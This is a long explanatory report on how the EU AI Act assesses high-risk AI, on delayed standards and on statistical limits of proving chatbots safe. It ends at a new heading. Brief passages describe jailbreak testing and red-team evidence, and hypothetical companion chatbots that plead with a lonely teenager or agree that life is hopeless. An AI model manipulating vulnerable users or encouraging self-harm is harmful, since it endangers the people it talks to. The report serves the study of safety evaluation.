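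EU legislators have used what they called the New Approach since 1985. As the European Ombudsman describes it, a law contains only "essential" requirements, and technical standards supply the detail. The AI Act follows this approach. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying that level for any product.

### A hospital tool, from classification to CE mark

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product's own law requires a third-party assessment. One example is software that estimates, from a psychiatric patient's answers and medical records, the chance that the patient will attempt suicide within a month, to help a doctor decide whether to admit the patient. EU law treats software with a diagnostic purpose as a medical device, and this device needs a third-party assessment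 because a wrong estimate could contribute to a death.

Article 9 requires the maker to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The maker must list the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must remove what risks it can through design, add controls for the rest, tell users what remains, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Before sale, it must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which are measures and pass marks the maker chooses before it sees the results.

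Setting the threshold before testing stops a company from lowering it after a bad result, but the company can still choose a low one at the start. For example, two makers of suicide-risk tools might test them on the records of 2,000 patients, of whom 100 attempted suicide. One maker requires its tool to flag at least 80 of the 100, and it flags 84. The other requires only 60, and its tool flags 63. Both tools meet their makers' thresholds. An assessor may object to the second maker's choice, but the Act does not specify a minimum.

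The Act also requires several built-in mechanisms. Article 12 requires the tool to log events automatically, so that investigators can later reconstruct what the doctor saw. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the tool be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard its output and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. A stop button makes sense for a robot arm, but the doctor's freedom to ignore the output matters more for software that produces one number per patient. An assessor can confirm in minutes that the software lets a doctor override it, but only a study with doctors would show whether a tired doctor does so when the estimate is wrong.

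Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness (for instance, whether the tool keeps working when its inputs contain errors) and cybersecurity. The maker has to declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions for use, so a hospital can compare two products if their makers measured accuracy the same way.

All of this goes into a technical file, which describes the tool's purpose, design, training data, risks and oversight measures, and includes signed and dated test reports. Medical device law separately requires clinical evidence. Once the assessor has issued a certificate, the maker signs a declaration of conformity, takes legal responsibility for it and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is the maker's own statement that the product complies, backed in this case by an outside certificate, though many buyers mistake it for government approval.

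After the sale, the maker must collect data on how the tool performs and use it to update the risk assessment. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, unless the maker described the change in advance and the original assessment covered it.

### When the maker may assess itself

The hospital tool needs a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out conformity assessments, but many other high-risk systems don't. Whether a system needs one depends on its kind and, for some kinds, on whether the maker has followed harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal.

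| System | Who assesses it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI in a product that must have an outside check, such as the hospital tool | A notified body, under the product's own law | None |
| AI in a product whose law offers self-assessment to makers that follow standards, as toy law does | The maker, if it chooses | Harmonised standards or official specifications must cover all the AI requirements as well |
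| Biometric systems, including those that infer emotions from a face or voice | The maker (Annex VI) or a notified body (Annex VII) | The maker may choose only if it has applied harmonised standards or official specifications |
| AI for hiring, education, credit, policing and the other listed uses | The maker (Annex VI) | None |

The second row reflects a clarification in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026. The Omnibus also confirms that biometrics is currently the only item on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) for which notified bodies have a role.

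In an Annex VI assessment, the maker checks that its quality management system complies, examines its own technical file against the requirements, and verifies that it developed the system as the file describes. No outsider has to read the file before the product goes on sale. An employer could therefore reject thousands of job applicants using software whose technical file only the maker has seen. The Act's recitals describe this as an arrangement for the initial phase, justified partly by the limited experience of existing certifiers, whose background is in product safety.

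Annex VII gives a notified body much broader powers. It can ask for the training and test data, demand more evidence, and run its own tests if it finds the maker's tests unsatisfactory. If every other reasonable means of checking has failed, it can get access to the trained model. These powers also apply to AI in medical devices. But a notified body that finds the maker's documentation convincing has little reason to use them.

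Assessment bodies also need staff who can judge machine-learning tests, and an organisation that has spent decades examining hip joints may have few of them. The Omnibus lets bodies already designated under product law assess AI in those products, provided that an earlier review covered their independence and relevant expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This avoids a queue at the start, but bodies that lack the expertise still have to acquire it.

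### Standards that do not yet exist

If a company follows a cited harmonised standard, authorities must presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" matters to companies because those that use their own method have to persuade an assessor or an authority that it is good enough.

The Commission requests the standards from two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose committees include experts from companies, universities and public bodies. National standards organisations vote on the finished text. The Commission then reviews it and, according to its *General FAQ*, submits it for citation only if it reflects the law accurately.

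Work on harmonised standards for the AI Act has gone slowly. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. The next deadline, August 2026 according to a Council of the EU timetable, passed with most of the standards unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports one harmonised standard and describes the rest as under development.

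EN 18286, the standard on quality management, gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a company organises its work, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and it supports compliance with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The claim "This standard changes everything" in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) is overstated, because a company that follows the standard gains no presumption that its product is accurate, robust or properly overseen.

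In July, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed draft standards on risk management, logging and cybersecurity as open for public comment, while those on bias and data quality had not reached that stage. The draft on accuracy and robustness contains "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular uses, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary from the German standards body DIN.

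None of this points to a numerical threshold. The only cited standard is about management, and a horizontal standard has to cover both hiring software and hospital tools, so it can hardly set one error rate for both. It can specify how makers should choose a metric, justify a threshold and record the result. The two makers in the example above could both follow such a standard and still sell tools that miss very different numbers of patients. Standards for single products could be stricter, as they are for brakes, but that would first require agreement on what the hospital tool should achieve.

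The delay in harmonised standards also affects who assesses a system. No set of these standards yet covers the requirements, so a maker of emotion-recognition software cannot use them as the basis for choosing self-assessment, which pushes it toward an outside assessor. A maker of hiring software can assess itself with or without standards, so the shortage leaves its system with neither an outside assessor nor an agreed method of assessment.

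To speed up work on the standards, the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked in October 2025 for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Small groups write faster, but they also give fewer people a say in what counts as acceptable risk to a patient or a job applicant. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the organisations develop these standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request is reasonable, since a document that triggers a legal presumption functions partly as legislation.

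### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including the hospital tool. According to its recitals, this was because the standards, other guidance, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were late. The Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

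*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the Parliament, summarises the arguments made before the vote. SME United, which represents small businesses, argued that such firms need standards and practical guidance before the duties apply. Telecoms companies wanted a full year between the completion of the standards and the start of the duties. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay, and non-governmental organisations and citizens who answered the Commission's call for evidence disputed the need for one. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical, so nobody weighed that saving against the harm the duties might have prevented during the delay.

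Companies could have complied without the standards, because the Act lets them use their own methods. A careful maker of hiring software could have listed the risks, chosen thresholds, run the tests and written the technical documentation by August 2026. It would have paid more, and an authority might later have rejected its method. The case for delay is stronger where the law requires an outside assessor, known as a notified body, because companies cannot hire one until a member state has designated it.

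The Commission first proposed to start the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. That would have kept companies from facing duties without tests, but it would also have let slow committees that include the regulated companies influence when the duties began. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, asked for fixed dates instead, and the final text has them. If the standards are late again, the duties will begin without them unless legislators postpone the dates a second time.

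Another provision extends the delay for some products. The duties do not apply to a high-risk system if its maker lawfully sold at least one unit of the same type and model before the starting date and the design has not changed significantly since. The maker of the hospital tool could sell one copy in July 2028 and keep selling that version for years under medical device law alone. Software developers rarely leave a product unchanged for long, which limits the exemption, but the exemption also gives them a reason to put off improvements. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to the law firm Cooley.

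Legislators do not always wait for standards. Since 2 December 2026, the same Omnibus has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as any system for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably. The recitals suggest measures such as data cleaning, refusal training and filters. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

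This wording is a better model than California's vetoed AB 1064, whose test was whether a chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of harm. A tester can check whether an output is reproducible by repeating the request, and one strange result in a million attempts would probably not count. The recitals leave "sufficiently" undefined, but inspectors can recognise the forbidden output. Judging "appropriate accuracy" across dozens of industries is much harder. Legislators can write a duty before the tests exist if the harm is this easy to identify.

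### Mental harm and companion chatbots

A hospital tool will have to go through the whole conformity assessment procedure because it estimates patients' suicide risk for a doctor. A companion chatbot will not, even if the same patients send it suicidal messages, because companionship is not among the areas listed in Annex III. Those areas include biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement.

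A companion chatbot could still be high-risk on other grounds. If its maker says that it treats depression, it is probably a medical device. If it infers emotions from a user's voice or face, it may fall under biometrics, but inferring them from typed words does not count because ordinary text is not biometric data. These classifications depend on the maker's intended purpose and the system's inputs, which indicate little about how much harm the chatbot could do. A company can avoid both classifications by calling its product a friend and limiting it to text.

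Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, covers all chatbots. It bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It applies even without a manipulative technique, provided the AI distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

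If a chatbot pleads with a lonely fifteen-year-old not to log off, a regulator could argue under Article 5 that the pleading is manipulative, exploits the user's age, and keeps the teenager awake and away from friends. The regulator would then have to show that the harm is significant and that the pleading is likely to cause it. A chatbot that agrees, warmly and at length, that life is hopeless may be more dangerous, but Article 5's ban is harder to apply to it because the chatbot may not have changed any of the user's decisions. Article 5 also requires no test or filing before release, so the company judges for itself whether its product is legal, and an authority investigates later.

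The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the Shadow of Mental Health* summarises criticism of the draft Act by Przemysław Pałka, a law professor at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. The draft banned certain practices that caused "psychological harm" but didn't define the term, and clinicians disagree on what it means. Some limit it to trauma or severe distress, while others include sadness, fear or addiction. Pałka warned that companies with a financial interest in a narrow definition would end up supplying one. He also objected that the draft made a company liable only if it had demonstrably caused such harm.

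The second objection is overstated, because the draft, like the final text, also covered practices likely to cause harm. The first objection still holds. Article 5 now refers to "significant harm", and the Commission's guidelines confirm that this can be psychological, but neither sets out how an investigator should measure it.

Pałka prefers protecting good mental health to waiting for damage. He borrows the World Health Organization's definition, which includes coping with stress, working fruitfully and contributing to one's community, and would count anything that raises the risk of a disorder as a danger. This approach suits a rule that applies before release, since a company can study risk factors before anyone falls ill. But it is broad enough to cover a video game that keeps adults up late and makes them less productive at work, and few people would ban a game for that. Pałka's more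 modest suggestion would be easier to apply. It would set stricter rules for systems that contribute to self-harm or eating disorders than for those that only take up people's time.

The Commission moved closer to regulating companionship directly on 17 September 2026, when it proposed the KIDS Act. AI companions open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that the duty would also cover general conversational chatbots, and asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, technology companies would have to prove that their services are safe by design. Unless someone develops a measure of emotional dependency first, the EU could adopt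 this duty years before there is a way to test for compliance, as it did with the AI Act.

### What a certificate proves

In March 2010, French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, was filling breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. The implants carried the CE mark, and TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system.

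TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel when the auditors came, and the auditors compared documents describing a compliant implant with what PIP chose to show them.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed on medical advice, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. In February 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that the medical device directive of the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. However, if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court also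 held that the directive involved notified bodies in order to protect patients, but that national law determined when a careless body had to compensate them.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent toward other women. Patients with the same implant, covered by the same certificate, could therefore have different chances of compensation depending on where they sued.

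Under the ruling, a notified body had to investigate further if it had evidence of a fault, but it was unlikely to find such evidence if it read only the manufacturer's documents. The certificate was good evidence that PIP had a quality system on paper and had described an acceptable implant, but not of what the implants contained.

Defenders of conformity assessment reply that PIP committed a crime, for which its founder went to prison, and that any system that relies on a manufacturer's information can be deceived for a while. They add that the EU learned from the scandal. Its 2017 medical device regulation requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test product samples. Defenders also argue that paperwork has practical effects even when nobody inspects it. A company that must write down its risks, tests and thresholds has to think about them,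 and prosecutors and injured users can hold it to its signed declaration. Niestadt cites researchers who regard the AI Act's requirements as "guardrails, not barriers" that may increase public trust in AI.

The reform addresses the court's ruling well for implants, since a surprise visit with a sample test could have caught PIP. It carries over only partly to AI. When software is installed at a hospital, checking that it is the certified version is easier than it was with silicone, because an inspector can compare the digital fingerprints of the installed and certified files. But when a model runs on the maker's own servers, the maker can replace it overnight, and an inspector needs access to those servers or reliable logs to know which version patients are getting.

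An AI maker can also be honest and still be wrong. PIP knew what was in its implants, but the maker of the hospital tool may not know that the tool will do much worse with teenagers or in another country's hospitals. It may sincerely report that the tool flagged 84 of 100 patients who later attempted suicide. A notified body could confirm every figure and make a surprise visit without discovering the problem. It would have to check whether the test included enough patients, and the right ones, to support the claim.

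## How much testing a claim of safety needs

The hospital tool's result came from 100 patients, of whom it flagged 84. If those patients were a random sample, the tool's true detection rate probably lies between about 75% and 91%. A hospital can work with a range that wide. A claim that failures are very rare is harder to test, because a test of ordinary size will probably contain no failures whether or not the claim is true.

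### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot mishandles a share *p* of its conversations with people in crisis, for example by encouraging self-harm. Testers run *n* such conversations, each independent of the others. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p*, the testers need enough conversations that a chatbot this bad would get through without a failure only 5% of the time:

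*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The top of the fraction is about −3 and, for small *p*, the bottom is about −*p*. Therefore

*n ≈ 3/p*, or equivalently *p ≈ 3/n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to language models and calculates the exact number of tests for rates down to 1 in 100,000. The last column below assumes a service with a million crisis conversations a week.

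| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Failures per week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 1 |

A company that tests its chatbot on 30,000 crisis conversations without a failure can claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 10,000 go wrong. If a million people a week had such conversations, a chatbot just under that limit would still fail about 100 of them a week, or more than 5,000 a year.

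"95% confidence" means that a chatbot at the limit would have failed at least once in 95% of such test series, not that there is a 95% chance that the chatbot is below the limit. A company that repeats the series until it gets one with no failures undermines this guarantee, since a chatbot at the limit has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 tries. Developers do something similar when they test many settings and release the one that passes. *C-SafeGen* (2026) describes a filter for language models with a statistical upper limit on its risk. The method corrects for testing many settings by dividing the permitted chance of error among them.

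The zero-failure test can also fail products that are safer than required. A chatbot with half the permitted failure rate would pass only about 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would still fail about a quarter of the time. A company can decide in advance to allow one failure, but it then needs about 47,000 tests.

Public test sets are much smaller than this. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. A perfect score on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, rules out only failure rates above 1 in 174. Very small samples can still show that a model is unsafe. *Lumos* (2025) tested two small models on ten prompts, combining each prompt with 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards). For several prompts, the results put one model's share of safe responses between 79% and 100%, which is too wide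 a range to support a safety claim. For three others, the share was at most 21%, which is low enough to reject such a claim.

Developers also have to say what they are counting. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report that its Claude 2 model gave a worrying response to four of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so readers cannot work out how often a user would get one. When conversations are long, the risk per conversation is much higher than the risk per reply. If 1 reply in 10,000 is dangerous and a conversation has 200 replies, about 2% of conversations will contain a dangerous reply.

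### Why 30,000 tests may be worth far fewer

Few testers will write 30,000 separate scenarios. They might write 1,500 and have a program produce 20 variants of each, with changes to the user's age, spelling or choice of words. A chatbot that handles one variant well will probably handle the other 19 well too, so each extra variant adds less evidence than a new scenario would. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by the design effect:

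*1 + (m − 1)ρ*

Here *m* is the number of variants per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. With 20 variants and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7. The 30,000 tests then provide about as much evidence as 4,500 independent tests, which rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,500, or 670 failures a week.

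Kaur warns that this use of the formula is only a first approximation, but related tests always make a clean record less informative. Adding variants of the same 1,500 scenarios barely helps, because even an unlimited number would be no more informative than 5,000 independent tests. By comparison, 6,000 scenarios with five variants each would be as informative as about 13,600. The company also cannot estimate the correlation from a clean record, because all the results are the same. It would have to take the figure from an earlier model that failed more often.

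The test conversations may also differ from real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public test set with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the test sets represent deliberate attacks. But a mismatch can invalidate a result. Suppose 5% of real crisis conversations use slang that the test lacked, and the chatbot fails in 1% of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 5 in 10,000, five times the limit, and no number of further tests without the slang would reveal this.

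Graders make mistakes too. Clinicians would need 5,000 hours to read 30,000 transcripts at ten minutes each, so the company will probably have another language model do most of the grading. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, finding none rules out failure rates above 1 in 8,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. This correction is small, but if the grader never detects a certain kind of failure, such as warm agreement that life is hopeless, its results provide no evidence about how often that failure occurs.

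The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but people adapt. Users who want a forbidden answer try again and tell others what worked. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much persistence can matter when an AI agent must pass four stages to complete a dangerous task. In testing, the agent fails all ten attempts at each stage. If a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the results support the same claim for only ten attempts. A user who can edit and resend the latest message in a chat keeps progress in much the same way. Both figures also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests, which the tests cannot establish.

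Finally, test results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. If the chatbot fails on test 20,000 and the company retrains it, the earlier successes came from the old version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this point about ordinary software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, where they noted that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault of unknown severity. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the software for a long time afterwards.

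### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced these limits long before today's chatbots. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that may have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take more than a million years, on average, with a single copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

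One proposed solution was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

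Chatbot companies also can't safely multiply the failure rates of two safeguards without evidence that the failures are independent. Suppose a crisis detector misses 1 crisis in 100, and the model behind it mishandles 1 in 100. If these failures were independent, both safeguards would fail in only 1 crisis in 10,000, and the company could establish each rate with a few hundred tests. However, an unusual phrase that causes the detector to miss a crisis may also cause the model to mishandle it. In the worst case, the two fail on exactly the same conversations, and the combined rate is 1 in 100. To show that the combined rate is lower, the company has to test the two together.

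Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can run very fast in tests. Chatbots partly fit, because a company can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. A limit of 1 failure in 10,000 conversations is also far easier to test than a limit of 1 in a billion flights.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what a clean record implies about the future. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for a time *t₀* without failing, should give it a probability of

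*t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

of running for a further time *t* without failing. For another period as long as the test, the probability is one half. By the same reasoning, a chatbot with 30,000 clean test conversations has an even chance of getting through the next 30,000, which at a million a week is about five hours of use.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could demonstrate the reliability that regulators expected of the most critical software. Aviation authorities had responded by certifying software based on good development practice, without a numerical limit on its errors. The EU's standard on quality management takes a similar approach. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice does not show that a particular product is reliable enough. They preferred the British nuclear industry's approach. Under its guidelines, designers could never assume that safety software fails less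 than once in 10,000 demands, and they had to add separate protection if they needed more safety than that.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement, the company would need about 11 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 500 years.

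More common events require far fewer miles of driving. By the same zero-failure method, Kalra and Paddock calculated 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. In an email discussion of the study, the safety engineer Peter Bishop suggested counting crashes for this reason, and because seat belts and airbags will still stop many of them from becoming fatal (Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a mailing-list post). Martyn Thomas replied that the comparison would be valid only if both fleets met the same conditions equally often.

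A chatbot tester can likewise count missed referrals instead of suicides. Missed referrals are common enough to count, and a company can look for them before release. But the link between missed referrals and suicides is much less well understood than the link between crashes and deaths.

### Adding what is already known

The rule of three uses only the test results, but an assessor may have other reasons to trust a system, and Bayesian statistics can include them. The assessor assigns a starting probability to every possible failure rate, then uses the test results to update those probabilities. When a test has no failures, though, the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and a convenient choice can make an unsafe system look safe.

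Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design goal". The method then considers every set of starting probabilities that fits this belief and uses the least favourable one. If *θ* is the initial confidence, *ε* the failure rate in the design goal and *p* the limit to prove, then after *n* tests without a failure the assessor's confidence that the system is below the limit is at least

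*θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]*

If cars are designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that they meet that goal needs 69 million miles without a death to conclude that they are at least as safe as people. This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million miles. Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020.

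Here is the same formula applied to the chatbot, with a design goal of 1 failure in 100,000 and a limit of 1 in 10,000:

| Confidence in the design goal before testing | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 10% | about 57,100 |

Prior evidence could thus cut the company's tests by almost three quarters, if it has grounds for 90% confidence. Car makers can point to simple backup systems that bring the vehicle to a safe stop and that engineers can check by conventional methods. A chatbot company might point to its earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who knows only that a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* should expect it to succeed again with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The company would need eight earlier chatbots that all met the goal to justify 90% confidence,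 and showing that just one of them met it would take about 300,000 clean conversations.

The same approach can carry a limited amount of evidence over from an old version to a new one. Suppose a car has driven those 69 million miles and the maker then updates its software. If the assessor is certain that the update made the car no less safe, no more driving is necessary. At 99% certainty the new version needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than the original did. More driving is needed because the assessor's strong initial confidence was in the old version, and the assessor is less sure that the new one is as safe. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that evidence similarly counts for less when a vehicle moves to a new setting. In its example, 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting replace about 120 in the new one. A developer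 that updates its chatbot every few weeks can reuse some old evidence, but it cannot simply add up the tests from every version.

Poor records reduce the value of evidence further. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record a safety monitor's errors without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. They found that even assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A crisis detector's log would have the same defect if it recorded only the total number of errors.

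### Getting more from each test

Simulation makes it practical to run many tests. A language model can play the distressed teenager in 30,000 conversations, which no company could arrange with real teenagers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. But they said the main doubt then becomes whether the simulated environment is accurate and whether the program that judges the results can detect a failure. Running more simulated conversations does not resolve either doubt.

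Testers can also concentrate on the dangerous cases and correct for this by weighting each result, a method called importance sampling. The weight is how common that kind of conversation is in real use, divided by how common it is in the test. Suppose that 1% of crisis conversations contain only indirect hints of suicide, and that the chatbot fails in no others. An overall limit of 1 failure in 10,000 conversations then allows 1 in 100 among the indirect ones, which a company can check with 299 tests instead of 30,000.

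This hundredfold reduction in tests depends on two facts about real use that the tests do not establish. If indirect hints occur in 5% of crises rather than 1%, the same 299 tests support a limit of only 1 in 2,000. If the chatbot also fails in some ordinary crises, the tests will miss those failures because they include only indirect hints. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically need detailed data or a validated model of the real environment. Companies with chatbots already in use can estimate how often indirect hints occur from their logs, within the limits of privacy law, but a company with a new kind of product cannot.

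Skilled attackers may provide more evidence per attempt than any fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a red team that breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If its campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to raise the odds ninefold that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. However, the 90% and 10% are invented, and real red teams seldom know their own rates. To estimate the first, they would have to attack a model already known to be unsafe. The whole campaign counts as a single test, however many messages it contains, because the attackers choose each message based on the last reply.

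### Setting limits by severity

A regulator can set a different maximum failure rate for each harm. It could allow excessive flattery in 1 conversation in 100, which a company can check with 299 tests, but instructions for suicide in only 1 in 100,000, which takes 300,000 tests. Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It should require 915 tests without a failure to conclude that the model fails 1 time in 200 rather than 1 in 100, and 92,097 to conclude that it fails 1 time in 20,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

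Looser limits make testing practical for common, moderate harms, including many of the companion chatbot behaviours that California's laws list. They help little with the worst harms, because the public will accept only very low rates of them. If the permitted rate is too low for any affordable test to confirm, Kaur recommends that developers say so and name the other evidence they are relying on.

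## Mathematical proof and runtime checks

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out how to ship a small program with a proof that it is safe to run, which is the most literal form of proving a product safe before use.

### A program that carries its own proof

Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), considered the owner of a computer who wants to run a stranger's program. A digital signature shows who wrote the program, but trustworthy people also make mistakes. Necula proposed that the stranger supply a proof, which the owner's computer checks in five steps:

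1. The owner publishes a safety policy, which sets out what a program may do (for example, which parts of memory it may read or change) and what it can rely on when it starts.
2. A small tool turns the program and the policy into one logical formula. If the formula is true, the program cannot break the rules.
3. The stranger proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The owner's computer works out the formula again from the program it received, and checks that the attached proof really proves it.
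5. If the check succeeds, the program runs at full speed without further checks.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give the example of an operating system that keeps a tag and a data value for each user. A user's program may read both, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. Suppose a program reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise writes new data. Its formula is roughly

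*may read the tag, and if the tag ≠ 0, may write the data*

The policy grants both parts, so the proof is very short. If the programmer forgets to check the tag, the formula becomes "may write the data", with no condition. The policy does not grant that, so no proof exists. Tampering with the program on its way to the owner also changes the formula, and the old proof then fails unless the altered program is also safe.

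Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. According to Necula, the filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent filters in a standard system that checked memory accesses at run time.

This arrangement would appeal to regulators because the developer does the hard work and the checker can be simple and cheap. The proof also concerns the exact program that will run, whereas the certificate for PIP's breast implants rested on the company's documents. But Necula and Lee called the difficulty of producing proofs automatically one of the most serious obstacles to wide use. Their policies also covered only a narrow kind of safety. A packet filter with a valid proof never accesses forbidden memory, but it may still discard the wrong messages.

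### Extending the idea to AI

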